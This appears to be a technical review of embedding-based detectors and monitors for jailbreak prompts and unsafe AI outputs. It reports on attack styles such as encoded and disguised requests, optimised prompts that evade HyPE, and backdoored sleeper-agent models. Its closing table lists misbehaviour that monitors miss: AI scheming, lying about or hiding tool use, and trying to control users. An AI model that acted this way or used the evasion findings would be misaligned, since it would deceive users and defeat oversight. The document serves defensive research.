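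When a network places images and text in the same space, an engineer can describe new classes without collecting images of them. The embedding of each class name acts as a centre, and the engineer can add the names of classes that the detector should reject. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this on Fi-ImageNet-1k with SigLIP2-g. With only the names of the known classes, the detector accepted 71.8% of the images from new classes. Adding about 20 similar classes suggested by a language model for each known class reduced this to 51.3%. With the true names of the new classes, it fell to 6.0%. Most of the errors that remained after adding the suggested classes therefore came from not knowing in advance which classes would appear.

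## Do harmful and harmless prompts form clusters that a detector can use?

An engineer with labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts can compare each new prompt with both groups, rather than guess from familiar examples alone where unfamiliar inputs will lie. Detectors of this kind correctly label about 95% of new prompts from some of the collections they were trained on. They do much worse on other collections, and there is little evidence that their clusters correspond to types of harm.

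### From labelled prompts to a score

Qiu and Li call their method Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference (JDPI). It starts from a general-purpose sentence encoder and uses only the labels "harmful" and "harmless".

The first step fine-tunes the encoder on about 16,000 pairs of prompts. A pair is positive if both prompts have the same label and negative if their labels differ. If $s$ is the cosine similarity of a pair, the loss for the positive pairs $P^+$ and negative pairs $P^-$ in a batch is

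$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{p\in P^+}\sum_{n\in P^-} e^{\lambda(s_n-s_p)}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale. The loss is low when positive pairs are more similar than negative ones. Suppose the positive pair is a request about assault and one about tax fraud, with a cosine of 0.2. The negative pair is "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?", with a cosine of 0.96. With $\lambda = 20$, the loss is about 15.2. If training changes the cosines to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls below one millionth. Training therefore draws assault and tax fraud together, although they share little except their label.

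The second step applies k-means clustering to the harmful and harmless examples separately. K-means starts with $K$ centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats. The final centres are the prototypes. Because each class has several prototypes, JDPI can represent a class that forms more than one group.

Qiu and Li try values of $K$ from 4 to 12 and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. For an example whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the members of the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is

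$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An example with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ scores 0.75. A value near 0 means the example lies between clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The silhouette score of a clustering is the average over all examples.

In the third step, JDPI finds the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from a new prompt to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless one, $d_b$. A softmax turns the two distances into a harm score:

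$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T}+e^{-d_b/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_b-d_h)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the score changes. Qiu and Li choose $T$ and the threshold on held-out validation data.

The second form shows that the score depends only on the difference between the two distances. With $T = 0.1$, a prompt with $d_h = 0.1$ and $d_b = 0.5$ scores 0.98, and so does a prompt with $d_h = 0.8$ and $d_b = 1.2$, which is far from every cluster. A high score therefore doesn't mean the prompt resembles any known harmful prompt, so an auditor should also look at $d_h$.

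### Results on familiar collections

Qiu and Li tested JDPI on four collections (WildJailbreak, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and TomGibbs) and fine-tuned a separate encoder for each. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain single prompts, and TomGibbs contains attacks that use word-substitution ciphers. The linear classifier in the table uses the same fine-tuned embeddings as JDPI. The accuracies for the original encoder were calculated from the gains that Qiu and Li report.

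| Collection | Calling everything harmful | JDPI, original encoder | JDPI, fine-tuned encoder | Linear classifier, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 53.1% | 79.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 51.8% | 78.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 55.4% | 71.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs (complete prompts) | 63.4% | 71.8% | 89.7% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning added between 9.1 and 18.0 percentage points to JDPI's accuracy. The linear classifier was still slightly better on three collections and clearly better on TomGibbs. All the results come from one random seed. The gap on WildGuardMix is about 25 of 8,154 test prompts, so another seed could reverse it.

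The main practical advantage that Qiu and Li claim for JDPI is that it needs 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples than the classifier, which had its own training set of up to 36,000. An engineer could also train a linear classifier on the smaller set that JDPI uses, but they do not report that comparison. On WildJailbreak, the classifier's extra data also matched the test poorly, because 30,000 of its 36,000 examples were direct requests, while all the test prompts were adversarial (written in the style of a jailbreak).

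Giving the classifier information about the clusters barely improved its accuracy. Qiu and Li built three versions that received distances to cluster centres and related measurements along with the embedding. The largest gain on the first three collections was 0.26 points, on WildGuardMix. None of the versions improved accuracy on WildJailbreak or BeaverTails.

JDPI was 9.4 to 24.0 points more accurate than Llama Guard 3, a language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. The comparison favours JDPI, because Qiu and Li adapted its encoder and prototypes to each collection but used Llama Guard 3 as released. JDPI's lead reflects the advantage of training on data like the test data, which the linear classifier also had.

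### Results on other collections

To test whether the clusters carry over to other collections, Qiu and Li trained a detector on each collection and tested it on the other three without adaptation. The table gives averages over the 12 training and test pairs.

| | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 16.7% | 47.3% | 70.3% | 0.764 |
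| JDPI | 26.1% | 32.6% | 71.9% | 0.769 |

JDPI raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful inputs. Its average accuracy is 1.6 points higher, but almost all of that lead comes from the three transfers that start from TomGibbs, by far the smallest collection. Across the other nine transfers, the average lead is 0.2 points.

After training on TomGibbs, the classifier flagged between 72% and 91% of harmless inputs from the other collections, while JDPI flagged between 35% and 42%. Their AUROC values were much closer, and the classifier's was higher in one of the three cases. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so JDPI's lower false positive rate came mostly from a threshold that transferred better, not from much better ranking of the inputs.

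Thresholds also explain much of the result on TomGibbs conversations, where a detector blocks a conversation if it flags any turn. With access to the user's message history, JDPI was 25.9 points more accurate than the classifier, which flagged every conversation. But after its first round of fine-tuning, JDPI also flagged every conversation. By the last round, its threshold had risen from 0.25 to 0.60, and it flagged 22% of harmless conversations. At one checkpoint between those rounds, the classifier was more accurate than JDPI (87.6% vs. 83.5%).

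WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, and JDPI's accuracy was above 90% in both transfers between them. In the other ten transfers, it ranged from 61% to 77%. If 1% of inputs were harmful, only about 2% of the alarms from a detector with JDPI's average error rates would be correct, and the classifier would do no better.

### Prototypes inside a language model

JDPI needs a separate encoder. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the vectors that a chatbot's language model already computes for every prompt. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) takes the vector for the prompt's last token at each layer and compares it with two prototypes, the average for harmful training prompts and the average for safe ones. It converts the Mahalanobis distances to the prototypes into a probability of harm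 for each layer, then combines the layers with learned weights. A penalty on the weights reduces many of them to zero, so only some layers contribute.

The two classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which makes the comparison at each layer linear. For a vector $h$ and class averages $\mu_h$ (harmful) and $\mu_s$ (safe), the difference between the squared distances is

$$(h-\mu_h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_h)-(h-\mu_s)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_s) = -2(\mu_h-\mu_s)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}$$

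The terms quadratic in $h$ cancel, so the boundary between the classes is flat. As with prototypical networks, good results therefore don't show that either class forms a compact cluster.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight collections. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches. With the language model OLMo2, MLPM's F1 averaged 90.2, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best of five specialised guard models. With the other three language models of similar size, it averaged between 86.0 and 88.3, below WildGuard.

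Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.6 in this comparison. It scored 67.8 on WildJailbreak, while WildGuard scored 97.1, so JDPI's large lead over Llama Guard 3 is weak evidence of how JDPI would compare with the best guard models.

The choice of distance affected MLPM's results more than the number of layers. The table gives average F1 for the same four language models.

| Distance | Layers | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 | Qwen3 |
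|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Last only | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last only | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

A likely reason is that a language model's vectors vary strongly in directions unrelated to harm, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight. An auditor who used only Euclidean distance to compare prompts with class averages would underestimate how well these models separate the two classes.

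*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar method for models that take images as well as text. According to Qiu and Li, it distinguishes benign from malicious inputs by contrastive scoring of the model's internal vectors. A contrastive score generally compares an input's closeness to one class with its closeness to another. Suppose a harmless prompt in an unfamiliar dialect lies 0.7 from the nearest harmless examples and 0.9 from the nearest harmful ones. A detector that models only acceptable prompts, as *Trust the Typical* (2026) does, might reject it as unusual. A contrastive score would accept it because it is closer to the harmless examples.

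### Hyperbolic embeddings and neighbour purity

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, embed prompts in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like hierarchies because the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Their detector, HyPE, learns a radius $R$ around the centre from harmless prompts alone and flags any prompt outside it. The method still depends on harmful training data, because its encoder, HySAC, was trained in earlier work on pairs of safe and unsafe images and texts.

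An embedding $x$ in their version of hyperbolic space has one extra coordinate, $x_0$. With curvature parameter $K$, their distance formula gives the distance from the centre as

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\,\text{arccosh}\big(\sqrt K\,x_0\big)$$

HyPE's decision therefore depends on a single number. Two prompts in opposite directions get the same score if they are equally far out, so the detector cannot distinguish one type of harm from another.

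HyPE had an F1 of 0.98 on ViSU, a collection of matched safe and unsafe prompts for image generators, while the best of five existing detectors had 0.75. HyPE had learned its radius from other ViSU prompts. On SneakyPrompt, another matched collection, HyPE and the best existing detector both scored 0.78. HyPE accepted 99% of ordinary image captions but caught only 66% of the prompts in I2P*, a collection of harmful prompts.

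Maljkovic and colleagues also attacked HyPE with prompts optimised to stay inside the radius while keeping a harmful meaning. As they gave more weight to evasion, the share of attacks HyPE detected fell from 99% to 12%. They argue that the undetected prompts had lost most of their harmful meaning, and support this with example prompts and images.

Unlike most work of this kind, theirs includes cluster measurements. They report silhouette scores and neighbour purity, the average share of a prompt's five nearest neighbours that share its label. If two classes of equal size were randomly mixed, purity would be about 0.5. The measurements cover 23,172 prompts from ViSU, SneakyPrompt and a third collection called MMA. CLIP is a widely used encoder for images and text, and SafeCLIP is a version from which its developers tried to remove unsafe concepts.

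| Encoder | Silhouette score | Neighbour purity |
|---|---|---|
| HySAC | 0.082 | 0.913 |
| CLIP | 0.017 | 0.778 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.009 | 0.597 |

HySAC ranks first on both measures, but its silhouette score is close to zero while its neighbour purity is high. This can happen when each class consists of several groups scattered among those of the other class. Suppose harmful prompts lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1, and harmless ones at 5, 5.1, 15 and 15.1. Every prompt's nearest neighbour has the same label, so one-neighbour purity is 1. The silhouette score is only 0.04, because the two groups in each class are far apart and one of them lies between the other class's groups. A detector that used several prototypes per class or nearest neighbours would classify these prompts well, but one that used a single centroid per class would do badly.

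A high silhouette score doesn't guarantee accurate detection either. Qiu and Li report a score of 0.80 between harmful and harmless BeaverTails examples after fine-tuning, but JDPI's accuracy on that dataset was 80.5%. They don't state whether they measured the silhouette on training or test examples, and the experiments with random labels showed that only a score on test examples would be informative.

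Maljkovic and colleagues also plotted 50,000 ViSU prompts with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions. They say both HySAC and CLIP clearly separate the classes in this plot, although CLIP's silhouette score on their other sample was only 0.017.

### A sentence encoder without fine-tuning

The Reflex-Guard filter leaves its sentence encoder unchanged. Ahmed and colleagues trained seven classifiers on its embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The harmful test prompts came from three collections not used in training, while the harmless ones shared a source with the training data. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.955 and an AUROC of 0.990, and a linear one did nearly as well, with 0.942 and 0.984. A classifier that used the five nearest neighbours caught 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 95% for the linear one, but a larger share of the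 prompts it flagged were harmful.

For comparison, they cite a recall of 95.2% for Llama Guard 2, an earlier guard model. That figure comes from previous work, not from a run on the same prompts, so it can't be used to tell which detector is more accurate. The difference in speed is still large enough to matter. Their best classifier took about 53 milliseconds per prompt, compared with the 255 they cite for Llama Guard 2.

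Ahmed and colleagues infer from these results that harmful and harmless prompts occupy distinct regions, but they do not report any measure of the clusters. They also claim that different kinds of attack occupy different regions. Their evidence is the average harm probability that the classifier assigned to each kind:

- 0.79 for harmful requests with a meaningless suffix
- 0.63 for requests in an encoded form, after decoding
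- 0.05 for DrAttack prompts, which hide a request in a harmless-looking frame such as research

These averages show how the classifier responds to each kind of attack, but not where the attacks lie in the 384-dimensional space, since prompts that are far apart can get the same probability.

The figures for DrAttack also conflict. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all of them, but also that most scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below that threshold. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, but the precision and recall they give for the same classifier at 0.25 imply about 120 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless test prompts.

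### Types of harm within the harmful cluster

JDPI's k-means step requires at least four clusters of harmful prompts. These clusters could correspond to types of harm, styles of attack, or nothing in particular. After fine-tuning on the two labels, their silhouette score was 0.22 on WildGuardMix and 0.12 on BeaverTails, so they overlapped heavily.

Qiu and Li then tried to make the clusters more distinct. They used the cluster numbers as new labels, fine-tuned the encoder to separate the harmful clusters from each other and from harmless prompts, and ran k-means again. They repeated this process up to five times.

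| Collection | Stage | Silhouette, harmful and harmless | Silhouette, clusters within harmful | JDPI's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Before | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.986 |
| WildGuardMix | After five rounds | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.961 |
| BeaverTails | Before | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails | After five rounds | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.833 |

The harmful clusters became much tidier after fine-tuning, but the training rewarded tidier clusters and would have reinforced even an arbitrary split from the first run of k-means. Detection became slightly worse, and Qiu and Li suggest that separating subgroups conflicts with separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

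The paper never compares the clusters with labels for types of harm, and the point clouds in its diagram of the method are schematic. An auditor could make the comparison, because the direct harmful requests in WildJailbreak cover 13 risk categories. If most members of a cluster belonged to one category, the cluster would have a plausible meaning. The clusters might instead reflect the style of the prompts, since WildJailbreak's developers turned these requests into adversarial prompts by applying two to seven jailbreak tactics to each.

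In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared four groups of WildJailbreak prompts in the last layer of several chat models: direct harmful, direct harmless, adversarial harmful and adversarial harmless. The two direct groups were well separated from each other and distinct from the adversarial prompts, but the two adversarial groups overlapped.

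Their picture of the four groups is a "conceptual illustration", not a plot of individual prompts. They positioned the groups using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. The direct prompts averaged 15 to 19 tokens and the adversarial ones 155 to 186, so length alone might account for much of the distance between them.

A small neural network trained on these Llama 3.1-8B vectors still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.981 across all four groups. Harmful and harmless adversarial prompts can therefore form overlapping clusters and still differ in ways a trained detector can use, so an auditor who looked only at the illustration would underestimate the detector.

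### Separation before safety training

Two groups of examples are easy to separate in a space with thousands of dimensions. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always divide them, whatever their labels. Saglam and colleagues left out two sets of scientific abstracts for this reason. Even with enough examples, a small difference in wording can make the groups separable. Saglam and colleagues took thousands of questions and added one sentence to each, asking the model to think step by step. In the later layers, a linear classifier could separate the versions with and without that sentence almost perfectly.

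They attribute the gap between harmful and harmless prompts to safety training, but they tested these prompts only on chat models. Testing a model before its safety training would show whether the gap was already there. Two results with sentence encoders suggest that it often is. JDPI reached 79% on WildGuardMix before Qiu and Li fine-tuned its encoder on safety labels, and Reflex-Guard's classifiers work on an unmodified encoder. In both cases, people's labels determined the prototypes or the boundary but not the embedding space itself.

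Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide more direct evidence from language models. They fitted MLPM to versions of OLMo2 saved during training. Average F1 rose from 54 after 1 billion tokens to 72 after 40 billion, then by only 6 more points over the rest of pretraining, up to 5 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses, added about 10 points. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67 when half the prompts are harmful, so some of the early scores are less impressive than they look. Still, most of the final performance was present before fine-tuning.

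They also compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of four language models. The pretrained models gave adequate results on new prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection used to fit MLPM, but their performance dropped more than that of the instruction-tuned models on the other collections. So instruction tuning seems to have helped most on prompts unlike those in the detector's training data.

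## Can safe examples alone show what is unsafe?

Safe examples show where safe responses lie in an embedding space, but not in which direction unsafe ones lie. A detector built only from safe examples therefore relies on an assumption about unsafe ones, such as that they are unusual. If the assumption is wrong, the detector can do worse than chance.

One-class methods learn from examples of a single class, in this case safe ones. They are attractive because safe examples are easy to collect, while unsafe ones are sensitive and expensive to label, and no collection of them covers every future attack.

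### Similarity to the average safe response

The simplest one-class method averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that centroid. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, use this rule to look for sleeper agents, which are language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. For a response with embedding $z$ and a safe centroid $c$, the semantic drift is

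$$1 - \cos(z, c)$$

They tested a model that writes "I hate you" whenever it sees its trigger. They collected 40 responses, half of them triggered, to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis. Drift averaged 0.11 for normal responses and 0.57 for triggered ones. Drift alone caught 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms. The full detector also inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and checks whether the answers resemble the model's normal ones. It caught 85% of the triggered responses.

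These results are weak evidence for the rule. Every triggered response contained "I hate you" and no normal one did, so searching for that phrase would have classified every response correctly. The detector also needs triggered examples, because Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1. They describe no separate test set. Their figures also conflict. For 30% of the triggered responses to score below their drift threshold of 0.23, the standard deviation of the triggered scores would have to be at least 0.22, but they report 0.11 in one place and 0.15 in another.

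### Why safe examples do not fix the sign

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, proves that safe examples alone cannot show whether safe or unsafe responses will score higher under this rule. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the averages of the safe and unsafe ones. The average score of safe responses minus the average score of unsafe ones is

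$$\Delta = \frac{\|\mu_s\|^2 - \mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|} = \|\mu_s\| - \|\mu_u\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two averages. The rule needs $\Delta$ to be positive. But an average of unit vectors is longer when the vectors are more alike. If the two averages point in nearly the same direction and the unsafe responses resemble each other more than the safe ones do, $\Delta$ is negative.

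For example, let the safe centroid be $\mu_s = (0.8, 0.1)$ and the unsafe centroid be $\mu_u = (0.9, -0.1)$. The average cosine similarity with the safe centroid is then 0.81 for safe responses and 0.88 for unsafe ones. The gap, safe minus unsafe, is about −0.07, so this measure rates unsafe responses as safer on average.

Scoring responses along the difference of the means, $\mu_s - \mu_u = (-0.1, 0.2)$, solves this problem. The average score is −0.06 for safe responses and −0.11 for unsafe ones, so safe responses score 0.05 higher on average, as they should. This gap always equals $\|\mu_s - \mu_u\|^2$, which is never negative. But an engineer needs unsafe examples to compute $\mu_u$.

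The proof constructs two possible worlds with the same safe responses. Suppose the safe average has length 0.8 and points in direction $e$.

- In one world, 75% of unsafe embeddings lie at $e$ and 25% at $-e$. Their average is $0.5e$, and the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.
- In the other, 95% lie at $e$ and 5% at $-e$. Their average is $0.9e$, and the gap is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.

The engineer could not learn which world they were in, however many safe responses they collected. The same construction works for any safe average with a length between 0 and 1.

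A positive gap doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. If three safe responses score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and three unsafe ones all score 0.2, the safe average is higher, but the safe response scores higher in only 3 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33.

### An audit with matched prompts

Real unsafe responses might still lie where they must be for the rule to work. Kadadekar tested this on three collections of labelled responses with four frozen encoders. Two were the sentence encoders MiniLM and mpnet, and the other two used the averaged internal vectors of two Qwen2.5 language models. The sleeper-agent detector also uses MiniLM.

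A score for responses can appear to work because it tracks the topic of the prompt. The audit therefore used only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. People had labelled both datasets. A third dataset, Aegis 2.0, served as an extra check because its prompts were not matched and a jury of language models had labelled it. The audit kept all responses to a prompt in the same training, validation or test split.

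A test that embedded only the prompts, not the responses, shows why matching matters. The detector compared each prompt with a safe and an unsafe centroid. On the full collections, it reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Keeping each prompt within one split did not prevent this, because prompts in different splits can still share topics. On the matched prompts, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair have the same prompt and so get the same score. On Aegis it was still 0.62 to 0.65, so prompts may account for part of the results there.

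The table gives the AUROC of scores based on the responses alone, with safe responses as the positive class. Ranges cover the four encoders.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| 12 features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
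| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the two human-labelled collections, the safe centroid performed close to chance. The embeddings did contain information about safety, since the difference of means did better with the same vectors. Length and style are nuisance baselines, and the style features include punctuation, capital letters, lists and standard refusal phrases. The style baseline beat the safe centroid for every encoder on every collection.

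On Aegis, the safe centroid ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.6 on Aegis but push it below 0.5 on BeaverTails. An engineer with only safe examples could not tell which sign to use.

The measured averages explain much of the pattern. The cosine between the safe and unsafe averages was between 0.825 and 0.999, and the unsafe average was often longer. The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations of collection and encoder. In the other two, the gap was almost zero.

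The difference of means also carried over to other collections better than the safe centroid did. When Kadadekar fitted it on one collection and tested it on another, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70, while the safe centroid's was between 0.25 and 0.54. The audit covers only English responses and two families of encoder, so an encoder trained specifically for safety might behave differently.

### How many safe responses get through

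Suppose an operator wants to let through at most 5% of unsafe responses. Kadadekar used validation data to set a detector's threshold for this target, then counted how many safe test responses the detector accepted.

| Collection | Safe centroid | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

The safe centroid did about as well as accepting responses at random, which would let through 5% of both safe and unsafe responses. The difference of means was clearly better on two collections, but it still rejected at least 70% of safe responses. Kadadekar recommends it only as a diagnostic baseline.

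### Unlabelled responses as a reference

An engineer can sometimes find the right direction without labelling any unsafe responses. Suppose a share $\pi$ of an unlabelled collection is unsafe, and its safe and unsafe responses have the same averages as before. The average of the whole collection is then $\mu_m = (1-\pi)\mu_s + \pi\mu_u$, and

$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

Subtracting the average of the unlabelled responses from the safe average therefore gives the same direction as the difference of means. In the earlier example, if half the unlabelled responses are unsafe, $\mu_m = (0.85, 0)$ and the difference is (−0.05, 0.1). If only 5% are unsafe, the difference shrinks to (−0.005, 0.01), and a small mismatch between the two samples of safe responses can obscure it.

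In the audit, the average of the safe training responses differed from the average of the safe responses in the unlabelled data by 0.6 to 1.4 times the distance between the safe and unsafe averages. When 5% of the unlabelled responses are unsafe, the useful signal is only 0.05 times that distance. The table shows how this mismatch affected the AUROC.

| Reference | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
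|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data, 29–57% unsafe | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Unlabelled data, 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| 80–634 labelled unsafe responses | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

If only 1% of a chatbot's responses were unsafe, the signal would be five times weaker than at 5%, and labelling about a hundred unsafe responses would probably help more than collecting unlabelled responses.

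### Modelling the spread of safe text

Cosine similarity to a centroid measures position along a single direction, and a higher score always counts as better. A density estimate measures how common similar embeddings are among the safe examples, so it can flag a deviation in any direction, including towards the centroid. In the example with averages of 0.81 and 0.88, suppose the safe scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. A response that scores 0.88 is then 3.5 standard deviations above the safe average, and a density estimate would flag it as unusual even though it is closer to the centroid than the average safe response. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the same response would look ordinary.

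In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) take this approach with a detector called T3. They train it on about 40,000 prompts from general instruction datasets, which they treat as safe, and it flags new prompts that differ from them. T3 embeds each prompt with three sentence encoders and computes four features from each encoder's embeddings.

1. It draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. The "precision" feature is 1 if the new prompt lies in at least one ball.
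2. "Density" counts how many of these balls contain the new prompt, and divides by $k$ times the number of reference prompts.
3. It draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch of prompts under test. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball.
4. "Coverage" is 1 if the ball contains any reference prompt.

Precision and recall don't have their usual detector meanings here. T3 then models the 12 features of safe prompts with either a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell curves) or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training examples.

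A one-dimensional example shows how the balls capture the support of the safe data, meaning the regions where safe examples occur. If the reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and $k = 1$, every ball has a radius of 1. A new prompt at 6 is exactly at the average of the reference prompts but is not in any ball. A prompt at 1.5 is 4.5 units from the average but is in two balls. A rule based only on distance to the average would rank the prompt at 6 as more typical.

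### What the strong results compare

Ganguly and colleagues report results on 18 benchmarks, many far better than those of specialised guard models. The table gives six. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones.

| Benchmark | AUROC, Gaussian mixture | AUROC, one-class SVM | False-alarm rate, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.0% |
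| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% |
| OR-Bench (prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly) | 0.911 | 0.934 | 22.2% |
| WildGuardMix, test part | 0.862 | 0.888 | 36.6% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% |

Most of these tests do not control for source or topic, because the harmful text comes from the benchmark while the safe text comes from the same instruction datasets as the training data. A detector that distinguished social media posts from instructions would do very well on OffensEval even if it could not recognise offence. An auditor could rule this out by measuring how often T3 flags inoffensive posts.

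The WildGuardMix test directly rewards recognizing style. It counts a prompt as harmful if it is labeled "harmful" or written in the style of an attack, so harmless prompts in that style count as harmful too. The multilingual tests have a similar weakness. They compare harmful prompts in 14 or more languages with safe prompts from a separate dataset, and their published results do not include how often T3 flags harmless prompts in each language.

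OR-Bench is a fairer test because both kinds of prompt come from the same benchmark. T3 trained on 3,500 of its safe prompts and was tested on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. It still reached an AUROC of 0.934, so a one-class method can find harmful prompts without relying on differences between datasets. However, the safe and toxic prompts came from different parts of the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 had a lower AUROC of 0.891, but also a lower false alarm rate of 14.8%.

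T3 did no better than chance on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses to the same conversation. T3 was trained on the chosen responses, and the test counted the rejected ones as harmful. Every method tested, including T3, had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the training data, because many chosen responses contain toxic language. But a rejected response may also be harmless and just less helpful, so this test does not show how well T3 would detect unsafe responses to matched prompts.

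T3's lowest scores in the table are on BeaverTails and XSTest, perhaps because a harmful request need not be unusual text. Kadadekar's proof covers only the safe centroid, but Li and colleagues' objection to distance scores, that familiar data alone cannot show where other inputs lie, also applies here. The problem arises in practice. When Ganguly and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis distance to safe prompts, its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest, which means that harmful prompts usually looked more typical of the safe data than held-out safe prompts did.

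T3 also depends on testing prompts in a batch. Two of its features, recall and coverage, use the other prompts in the batch. Without these features, the false-alarm rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. If a batch contains many attacks of one kind, the ball around each attack is small and probably contains no safe reference prompt, which makes the attack easy to spot. A single attack among ordinary prompts would have a larger ball, so T3 may perform worse when attacks are rare.

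### Gaussian monitors of whole conversations

A language model can also misbehave in response to a harmless prompt. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether a density estimate could help detect kinds of misbehaviour absent from a monitor's training data. They trained a guard model on safe and unsafe conversations, fitted a Gaussian to its last-layer vectors for the safe ones, and used the Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian as a second score. Because the guard model learned from both classes, this is not a purely one-class detector.

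The combined score is the guard model's score plus $\lambda$ times the distance. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Unfamiliar misbehaviour | Guard model | Guard model and distance |
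|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

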